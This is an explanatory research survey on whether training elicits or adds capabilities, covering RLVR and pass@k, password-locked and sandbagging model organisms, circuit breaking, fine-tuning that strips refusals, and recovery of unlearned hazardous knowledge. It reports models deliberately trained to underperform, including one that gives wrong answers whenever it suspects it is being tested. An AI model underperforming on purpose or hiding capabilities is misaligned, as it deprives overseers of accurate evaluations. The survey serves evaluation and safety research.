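Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks where a program can check each result, for example by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the model's code against tests. Under the budgeted definition, a successful run shows that the original model can reach the new score, as long as the modification class includes reinforcement learning. It doesn't show whether the model could already solve the problems before this training. Since 2025, researchers have tried to find out mainly by giving the original model many attempts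 at each problem.

### Counting a success in any of k attempts

The measure they use, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Whether the model appears able to solve the problem therefore depends on which test is used.

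Testers don't know p, so they generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers drawn from the n would include a correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Two correct answers out of 256 give a pass@128 of 75%. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

Because pass@k is averaged over problems, training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, and training raises that rate to 90% on one problem but reduces it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

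### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained with RLVR, using six mathematics tests and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Trends were similar in programming and visual reasoning.

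They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows its scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
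| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a new Omni-MATH problem in one attempt, but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. This reduction isn't inevitable, since three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored between 0.1 and 0.6 points above the base model at 256 attempts on the same problems. Some of the gain at one attempt may also come from better formatting, because the base models had no examples in their prompts and often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses.

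### The case for sharpening

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, which researchers often call sharpening, and doesn't add new ones. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19, and the base model solved the same 19 and four more. On two AIME problems, the base model assigned a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote.

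Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. This shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in reasoning ability when there is one.

Still, finding a solution among a model's possible outputs means little by itself. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually solve every problem, just as an unlimited modification budget would make every capability count as present. The sharpening argument therefore depends on the number of attempts being modest, and Yue and colleagues defend 1,024 as a practical number.

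A model given 1,024 attempts at a problem can get it right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once about 64% of the time. To allow for this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning, and the trend remained on the other 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because code has to pass a set of tests. Luck probably inflates the base models' scores on some tests, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

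### Training for longer

Another reply is that the training runs were too short, or covered subjects that the base models already handled well. ProRL is a method for much longer runs, meant to keep the model exploring, and its developers argue that it can substantially expand reasoning in less familiar domains. Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared two 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL models with their starting model, giving each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts on most questions.

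The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 points, the earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of attempts. On another graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

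The 48 new questions are evidence against the strongest form of the sharpening claim, but they don't show that the starting model had no chance of solving them. If it fails a question 8,192 times, we can be fairly confident only that its chance per attempt is below about 0.04%. More attempts might also recover some of the 175 losses. If training raises a success rate from 0.01% to 50%, it seems arbitrary whether we say it sharpened an ability or added one.

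The starting model was also not an ordinary base model but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same distilled model that *Tina* started from.

### Sorting problems by their chance of success

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, the 2026 proposal to define capability by the probability of solving each problem, sets numerical thresholds for these categories. A problem counts as infeasible if the model's chance per attempt is below about 2.3%, which is roughly the upper confidence limit after 128 failures in a row. It counts as reliably solvable if the chance is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. "Reliably" overstates this, because a model at that threshold would fail all eight attempts about a third of the time.

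The thresholds matter most for problems with several steps. If training raises a model's success rate on each of five independent steps from 30% to 70%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.3⁵ = 0.24% to 0.7⁵ = 16.8%. On this view, training can add the ability to solve a problem just by making the model better at steps it could already sometimes do.

The experiment behind the proposal used invented algebraic systems. In one, the model combines two groups of letters by moving each letter forward by its partner's position in the alphabet, with A counting as zero, so A, C, Z and B, B, C give B, D, B. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models were trained only on single operations, then tested on chains of two to five. After training, they could reliably solve 22.6% of the problems they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single operations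 they had previously done well.

This result contradicts Yue and colleagues less than it appears to. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so it would usually lack the ability by the 2026 proposal's standard. Its chance rises to 92% in 1,024 attempts, so it would usually have the ability by Yue and colleagues' standard. Training with thousands of single operations may also have taught the models some of the invented rules, which would be more than sharpening.

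### New combinations of old skills

A model could know every step without knowing how to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with functions that transform strings of text. They report that once a model knew the individual functions, it could learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the output of another. They count this as a new skill.

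*Select and Improve* (2026) reached a more limited conclusion with chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning taught models to solve chains of three to five parts when earlier supervised fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Models fine-tuned only on single problems did not improve with reinforcement learning on the longer chains, even though they could solve each part. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately mostly failed on problems that required both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy.

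The disagreement may stem from differences in how often the model combines the skills correctly before training. Training stalls when every attempt fails, as in Hou's experiments. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer, but with a 0.01% chance, fewer than 0.1% do. A few examples of combined skills might raise the rate enough for training to make progress. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that problems beyond the model's reach need some outside structure before rewards can help. If so, the model learns partly from that structure.

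### Training on one problem

The best evidence for elicitation comes from training runs that supply almost no information about mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem at a time, with a separate run for each problem. Training on one of these problems raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems that included that one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on almost any of the other problems they tried also raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more.

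Another problem that worked was about wind pressure on a sail. Before training, the model usually reached the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. The answer key gave 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate, and the model already answered 12.8 in 6.3% of attempts. The answer key therefore supplied about 4 bits of information, and choosing this problem out of 1,209 could add about 10 more. Those 14 bits can't contain the algebra and geometry needed for MATH-500, so the model must have had nearly all of it beforehand.

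The model still trained extensively on this one example. Each step used 1,024 attempts at the problem, so 1,400 steps used more than 1.4 million attempts. Scores on other problems kept improving long after the model had mastered this one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the improvement comes from fixing the format of the answers, whether the model is trained on one example or the full set. They also raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points without rewarding correct answers, by training the model to make its outputs more varied. The low starting score therefore understated what the model could do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several reinforcement-learning papers for understated starting scores, and argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

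### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and it still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. They attribute this to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token at 90% can rise to 100%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards can then strengthen what the model already tends to do, which for this model included reasoning in the style of computer code.

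*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the Qwen gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release.

That suggests the Qwen model had seen the older tests. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test from May 2025, neither model could complete any problems this way. They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, and it improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones.

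If the model had memorised the problems, random rewards may have made it better at recalling answers. Contamination could also inflate the base models' pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' comparison, since Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems in the same test. Contamination probably doesn't explain the gap on Minerva, where the two Qwen models tested completed only 0.37% of the problems.

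Contamination doesn't explain all the gains, either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards on other models and argues that clipping's effect is too small to cause them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

| OLMo-2 7B checkpoint | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
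|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | Not stated | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training (3.9 trillion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| After 5 billion tokens of mid-training | 13.5% | Not stated | 26.8 points |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the gain in the last row must depend on what the model had already learned and on cues in the prompt. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs on a slightly later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

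The effect is also erratic. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average gain reached 59% or more, and across twelve mid-training checkpoints the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain. Mao and colleagues define what a model can reach as the best average score any allowed training procedure achieves within a budget. Because they use an average, a single lucky run would not be enough under their definition, though it would count under the budgeted definition.

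### Presence and reliability

If the base model solves a problem with valid reasoning within 256 attempts, it could already solve that problem before training, so a higher pass@1 afterwards means only that it solves the problem more reliably. Most of the measured improvement on familiar mathematics is this gain in reliability. The single-problem experiment is also evidence that the ability was already present, because the training supplied too little information to teach the subject. Results from training with random rewards are evidence for this only on problems the model can't have memorised, so the OLMo-2 results are more informative than the Qwen results on MATH-500.

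Reliability gains can matter as much as new abilities. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts can be good enough when answers can be checked automatically, but in a task with many steps, it usually isn't possible to retry every step 256 times. Raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% can therefore let a model complete multi-step tasks that it couldn't before.

Given the results on ProRL and combined skills, the claim that reinforcement learning never adds anything seems too strong, though these experiments also give little support to the claim that it readily invents new strategies. As of October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated, and *Checking the Checkers* calls the dispute over random rewards open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Better experiments won't settle all of the disagreement,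 because part of it is about how many failures count as inability. Most of the evidence also comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, whose developers rarely know exactly which skills the models learned in pre-training. With password-locked models, researchers know the ability is there because they hid it themselves.

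## Capabilities hidden by training

Testers can check their results on a password-locked model against a known answer. They can enter the password to see what the model can do, then measure how much of that performance another method recovers without the password.

To build these models, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two sources of answers to the same problems, which they call policies. The strong policy was a capable model that they had trained further on the task. The weak policy was a much smaller model that they had trained to imitate the strong one, so that it at least attempted the problems. They then fine-tuned the capable model on two kinds of examples:

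- the problem without the password, followed by the weak policy's answer
- the problem with the password before and after it, followed by the strong policy's answer

The locked model then performs about as badly as the small one unless the prompt contains the password. For programming problems, the capable model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the small one was Pythia-1B. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a different phrase, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model learned to ignore wrong passwords.

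The password is only eight ordinary words, so the locked model has the hidden capability under any definition that allows short prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to know whether testers could unlock the capability without knowing the password. Their four main tasks were programming, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the bug in a program, and answering the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU. For MMLU, they used the correct answers as the strong policy.

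### How many demonstrations it takes

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer is more informative than the letter of a correct option, and harder to memorise.

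The gap is smaller when the budget is measured in bits. At 2 bits each, 300 correct letters supply 600 bits, the same as one 300-token program that averages 2 bits per token.

In another version, the password was the language of the problem instead of a phrase. The model solved mathematics problems well in English but imitated the weak policy in Spanish. A few correct Spanish solutions were enough to unlock its ability in Spanish.

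The locks were also somewhat fragile. On two of the four tasks, training on the weak policy's own answers slightly raised the locked model's score. Some of the improvement from good demonstrations may come from weakening the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues found this effect too small to explain their main results.

Unlocking one skill often unlocked others. When all 512 demonstrations came from one kind of problem, scores on the other kinds usually recovered as much as when the demonstrations covered every kind, though on MMLU this varied by subject. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also helped with the other. This happened even when each skill had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

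Fine-tuning on one task doesn't always unlock hidden skills at other tasks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and a second team tried to identify them. Two of the five models in the main game, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on many tests. After fine-tuning on one worked answer to a science question, it improved by 17 percentage points on a set of hacking exercises and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercises, and demonstrations of other tasks barely improved its performance on them. Testers who hope to avoid writing dangerous demonstrations therefore can't rely on harmless ones to unlock a narrowly hidden skill.

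Training on one demonstration of the right task unlocked both models, but it often raised scores by more than unlocking alone would. It raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. One of the models with no hidden capabilities gained 10 points on a difficult science test. Some of these gains may come from selection, because the testers trained on the demonstration many times and kept the version that scored best.

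In the tic-tac-toe test, a single demonstration of a winning game could teach a model the whole skill. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so the model could win every time by repeating that game. After fine-tuning, most models won nearly 100% of their games, including models with no hidden ability. So the size of the improvement is a poor measure of how much ability was hidden.

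### When demonstrations are poor or missing

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but worse than they were with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they trained on.

Even good demonstrations can fail to unlock a capability if the model can't imitate them well. When the task was to explain mistakes in programs, training on the strong policy's explanations brought the model up to its performance with the password, but training on the reference explanations never did. The strong policy's explanations were probably easier to imitate because they came from another version of the same model.

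A limit of 500 fine-tuning examples means little unless the tester also specifies who writes them. If a model's hidden skill exceeds that of any available expert, nobody can write good enough demonstrations. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues think their results weaken the conclusions testers can draw from such tests.

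Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations if testers can recognise a correct answer. In one method, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on 64 of the best. After a program had graded all 32,000 answers, this method had recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, where a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never solves a problem, and it failed when the locked model produced random tokens instead of weak answers.

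Combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning works better. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was more effective after training on a few mediocre demonstrations. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, report that Ryd and colleagues have since recovered almost all of the hidden performance with help from only a weak model, by fine-tuning on its answers and then using it as the grader for reinforcement learning. So the limit that Greenblatt and colleagues found with weak demonstrations applies to fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.

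### Abilities that fine-tuning failed to unlock

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues added a second protection, circuit breaking, to password-locked models. This further training pushes a model's internal activity away from its usual values when the password is missing. On programming tasks, the resulting model resisted prompting but not fine-tuning, according to Finke and colleagues.

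*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* tested several methods on both kinds of Mistral model, and the most effective method depended on the model. The table shows each model's accuracy without the password.

| Mistral model | Fixed opening | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57% | 58% | 39% | 28% |
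| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 50% | 51% | 21% | 18% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 61% | 27% | 55% | 58% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 25% | 28% | 34% | 29% |

A tester who tried only fine-tuning on the password-locked models would have missed much of what a simple prompt could bring out. The fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. Another method, which trained small replacements for selected attention heads, reached 52% on both password-locked models. Since that training worked, ordinary fine-tuning did badly because of how it changed the models.

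Other experiments had more success with ordinary fine-tuning. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, built eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the gap between each model's scores with and without the password. But when they added circuit breaking to a password-locked model, no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap.

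That model still had the ability. With the password, it scored within 4 percentage points of the original model, and removing the circuit-breaking adapter turned it back into an ordinary password-locked model. Circuit breaking doesn't always work this well. Fine-tuning raised one of the Mistral models in the table to 58%.

Le and colleagues also show that the way answers are scored can exaggerate success. They tried their own method, reference-grafting, on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Reference-grafting resets a few components of the model's internal activity to the values they have when the model performs well. It recovered 89% of the gap when they scored only which answer the model favoured, but 35% when they counted only coherent written answers.

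Finke and colleagues report an even more resistant model. In each of their seven standard tests, it found at most 8% of the hard-to-spot flaws in a set of programs, compared with 71% for the original model. In its private reasoning, however, it still identified the flaws about as often as the original did. Its score rose to 40% only after 512 steps of training on unrelated conversations.

These failures show that a capability can be present even though none of the methods a tester tries can reach it.

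A low score can itself reveal a hidden capability. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to give wrong answers whenever its prompt suggested that it was being tested. It got 4% of multiple-choice science questions right with such prompts and 85% otherwise. Guessing among four options would get about 25% right, so the model must have identified most of the correct answers to avoid them.

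A model that imitates a weaker one leaves no such clue. The testers in Taylor and colleagues' game classified only one of the five models correctly when they could read the models' answers, change their prompts and examine their internal activity. They classified two correctly once they could also train the models.

Recovering abilities that researchers deliberately locked behind a password is also limited evidence about abilities that models might hide for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models may follow a simple rule about the password, and that training on the strong policy's answers may have made the hidden behaviour unusually easy to bring out.

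### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

A few examples can restore a skill, perhaps because fine-tuning usually leaves the original skill in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, use the term "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning adds. They studied small models doing artificial tasks so that they knew exactly which skills each model started with.

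In one experiment, researchers gave a model the ability to count one letter in a string and then fine-tuned it to count another. Suppose the model starts by counting a's and is fine-tuned to count b's, but every training string has exactly three more b's than a's. The model can get every training example right by counting the a's and adding three. If it does this, it will answer eight for a new string with five of each letter. It still counts a's and then changes the result, even though it looks as though it has lost its old skill and learned a new one badly.

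Jain and colleagues found that a simple classifier could often still recover the old answer from the model's internal activity. Removing a few weights or neurons could make the model perform its original task again. Further training on some of the original data also restored the old skill within a few gradient steps. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on TinyStories.

Deleting a few neurons is the most convincing of these tests because it gives the model no new examples of counting. Further training on the original data could have taught the skill again.

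Jain and colleagues define a capability by what happens inside the model. A model has a capability if, for every input in some stated range, a simple calculation on the activity of one of its layers gives the right result. The model can therefore have a capability that never appears in its answers. They call this definition idealised and don't expect all the skills of a real language model to meet it.

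They studied fine-tuning with learning rates well below those of pre-training, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and they claim only that such training rarely changes the underlying skills. Longer training or higher learning rates might do more damage.

Greenblatt and colleagues checked whether their results depended on adding the lock to a finished model. They trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply a series of simple functions to a list of numbers. Some models learned the task first and were locked afterwards, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small. Adding the lock late therefore explains only part of why these models are so easy to unlock.

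Le and colleagues' work suggests what the layer might look like in a larger model. In one password-locked model, they gradually moved a few components of the internal activity from their locked values towards their unlocked ones. Accuracy hardly changed at first, then rose sharply about 60% of the way. Some earlier attempts at steering may have failed because the push was too small to have much effect.

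The same mechanism could hide quite different knowledge. Components that Le and colleagues identified with school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology, which may be why unlocking one skill often unlocks others. But components from a model that was following instructions to underperform didn't unlock one that had learned to underperform through fine-tuning, so a tester has to know or guess how the model was made to underperform. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also reports unlocking models without changing their weights. It covers four kinds of lock, and the method worked where its theory predicted it would.

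### Reversing refusal

Safety training could also be a thin layer. Greenblatt and colleagues cite four studies from 2023 that found fine-tuning on very few examples could undo the safety training of models including Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4. One of the studies found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety even when the user didn't intend it to, as Jain and colleagues' account would predict.

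Those models are now old, and we can't infer from the results how much fine-tuning would reverse the safety training in the latest ones. More recently, Taylor and colleagues trained models based on Llama 3.3 70B to stop refusing, and refusals quickly fell to almost zero. Safety training was therefore still easy to reverse in at least one widely used open-weight model at the end of 2025.

Harding and Sharadin conclude that refusal affects only whether a model will help and leaves its ability intact, which is a natural conclusion if so little training can make the model comply. A few examples can't contain all of chemistry or programming, so most of the knowledge the model uses after this training must have been there already.

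However, a model that agrees to a request may still carry it out badly. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a set of harmful questions correctly before safety training. After someone reverses the training, the model attempts 98% of the questions but gets only 45% of those right, for an overall score of 44%. A tester who counts only refusals would think the model had fully recovered, even though its score had fallen by about a quarter.

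This kind of damage does occur. Taylor and colleagues' models scored lower on most other tests as they stopped refusing. Finke and colleagues found that briefly training their original model on a weaker model's answers to unrelated questions cut its success at finding difficult flaws from 71% to 32%. The original model had no hidden ability, so the training itself made it worse at the task, or at least less likely to report the flaws it found.

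The examples can also teach the model something new. Greenblatt and colleagues note that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it may be unclear whether it brings out a hidden capability or puts one back. If the examples include detailed answers to harmful questions, the model may learn facts or methods from them. Such learning matters most for narrow tests, where one example can contain much of the solution, as it did in tic-tac-toe. It is much less likely to explain a large improvement across many unrelated questions.

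The developer can often separate these possibilities by giving the same questions to a copy of the model saved before safety training. If the model's score after the reversal matches the earlier copy's, its ability probably survived. A lower score suggests that the safety training or its reversal weakened it, and a higher score suggests that the examples taught the model something or brought out ability that the earlier copy didn't show by default.

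Outside testers rarely have the earlier copy. They can instead test the refusing model on harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as finding and repairing a security flaw. This avoids retraining the model, but a good score is only indirect evidence that it can do the harmful task, because exploiting a flaw may require steps that repairing it does not.

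## Capabilities recovered after unlearning

Developers may use unlearning to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, not just decline to share it. Afterward, the model usually fails questions about the chosen material, but a little further training often makes it answer them correctly again. This training either brings out knowledge that the unlearning only hid or reteaches knowledge that the unlearning removed.

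In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues measured how little training it takes to recover unlearned capabilities. They used eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm. They then tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%.

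The researchers tried six ways of changing each model's weights or internal activity. For four of the unlearning methods, the table gives the best score reached with any of these changes and a score for the quality of the model's replies in conversation.

| Unlearning method | Biology score after unlearning | Best biology score after a change | Conversation score (original: 7.8 out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
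| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

Each fine-tuning run used at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Only TAR, a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning, resisted it well, but its models often produced text that was not fluent. Che and colleagues tested only versions of one model, so other models may respond differently.

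A gain of 25 points on this test means about 300 more correct answers. A single update on 64 passages seems unlikely to teach a model that many answers. But the passages came from biology papers, in some runs from the same collection that the unlearning had targeted, so the training may have taught the model some of the knowledge it needed.

### Relearning time

Researchers often measure relearning time, the number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to regain its earlier accuracy. They take fast relearning as a sign that the knowledge was still in the model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this measure has no reliable baseline. For example, a model might regain a lost date after five steps of training on a sentence that states it, but a model that had never known the date might also need only five steps.

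For small systems, researchers can get a baseline by training a second model without the material. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are compact models of linked facts, and fine-tunes both models in the same way. Retraining a large language model from scratch usually costs too much.

Slow relearning does not prove that unlearning removed the knowledge. Some methods are designed to make a model harder to fine-tune, and a developer could use one to increase the relearning time without removing any knowledge.

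Relearning time is still a good measure of how much effort someone who has the material would need to make the model useful again, which is what matters under the budgeted definition. A tester needs a different measure to find out whether the unlearning removed anything.

### Removal as zero mutual information

Deeb and Roger define removal by what the weights reveal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

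I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model would have learned that date instead. If unlearning removes the answer, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases, so no method could recover the year from them.

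If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit. Reading the right year from the weights 90% of the time shows that they still contain at least 0.53 bits about it. A method that does no better than chance shows much less, because another method might work. The mutual information would be above zero even if the weights held the year in such a scrambled form that nobody would ever find a way to read it.

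The definition applies only to questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge. Anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out most years as its founding date, but not 1949.

A model can fail a question without meeting this standard, and some ways of making it fail can leave evidence of the answer. One method that Deeb and Roger tested trains the model on every wrong option of a multiple-choice question. If the model learns to favour all three wrong options, the right answer is the one left over. Similarly, the small Qwen model that Le and colleagues trained to underperform scored far below chance, which was evidence that it was avoiding the right answers.

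### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a large model, since that would take many training runs with different versions of the facts. Deeb and Roger instead make a model unlearn a set of facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the rest. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and Pac-Man came out in 1980. If retraining on the first date helps the model recall the second, the weights must still have contained the second, because it can't be inferred from the first.

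They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods:

- Gradient difference raises the loss on the unwanted material while ordinary training protects other text.
- RMU disturbs the model's internal activity when it reads the unwanted material.
- Random incorrect answers trains the model on the wrong options.

The researchers used three sets of questions that the model could already answer after pre-training. One covered the years of twentieth-century events, one came from MMLU, and one was a filtered version of WMDP. They divided each set into five groups of 157 questions and made the model unlearn all five. They then retrained it on four groups (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth, doing this twice with a different test group each time. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so the unlearning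 had to remove the fact itself to succeed, not just one way of stating it.

They measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Both accuracies are for the test group. When unlearning was limited so that accuracy on other material fell by at most 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets.

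The recovery rate isn't corrected for guessing, so it overstates how much came back. If the original model scores 80% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 70.4%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the unlearned model regained 45.4 of the 55 points above chance, or 83%. By either calculation, most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining restored much of its knowledge of the years.

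They also checked that the retraining didn't teach the test answers, using invented names with random years of birth so that no birthday could reveal another. They trained a model that had never seen these birthdays on four of the five groups, and its best score on the fifth was 31.2%. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the difference could come from choosing the best result across several learning rates and stages of training.

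### Facts added by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger got a different result when they tested unlearning on the invented birthdays. They fine-tuned the model on the birthdays, applied unlearning, and then retrained it as before. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a model that had forgotten everything would still have a recovery rate of about 25% by guessing. These two methods may therefore have removed almost all of the birthdays.

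Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easy to remove because fine-tuning had stored them only in a thin wrapper, like those Jain and colleagues studied. Knowledge from pre-training is not in that wrapper.

Many tests of unlearning rely on knowledge that researchers have just put into the model. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. *PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU and similar benchmarks evaluate only knowledge gained through fine-tuning. With invented facts, researchers know exactly what the model learned and when. But a developer who wants to remove hazardous biology has to remove knowledge that the model picked up from many documents during pre-training.

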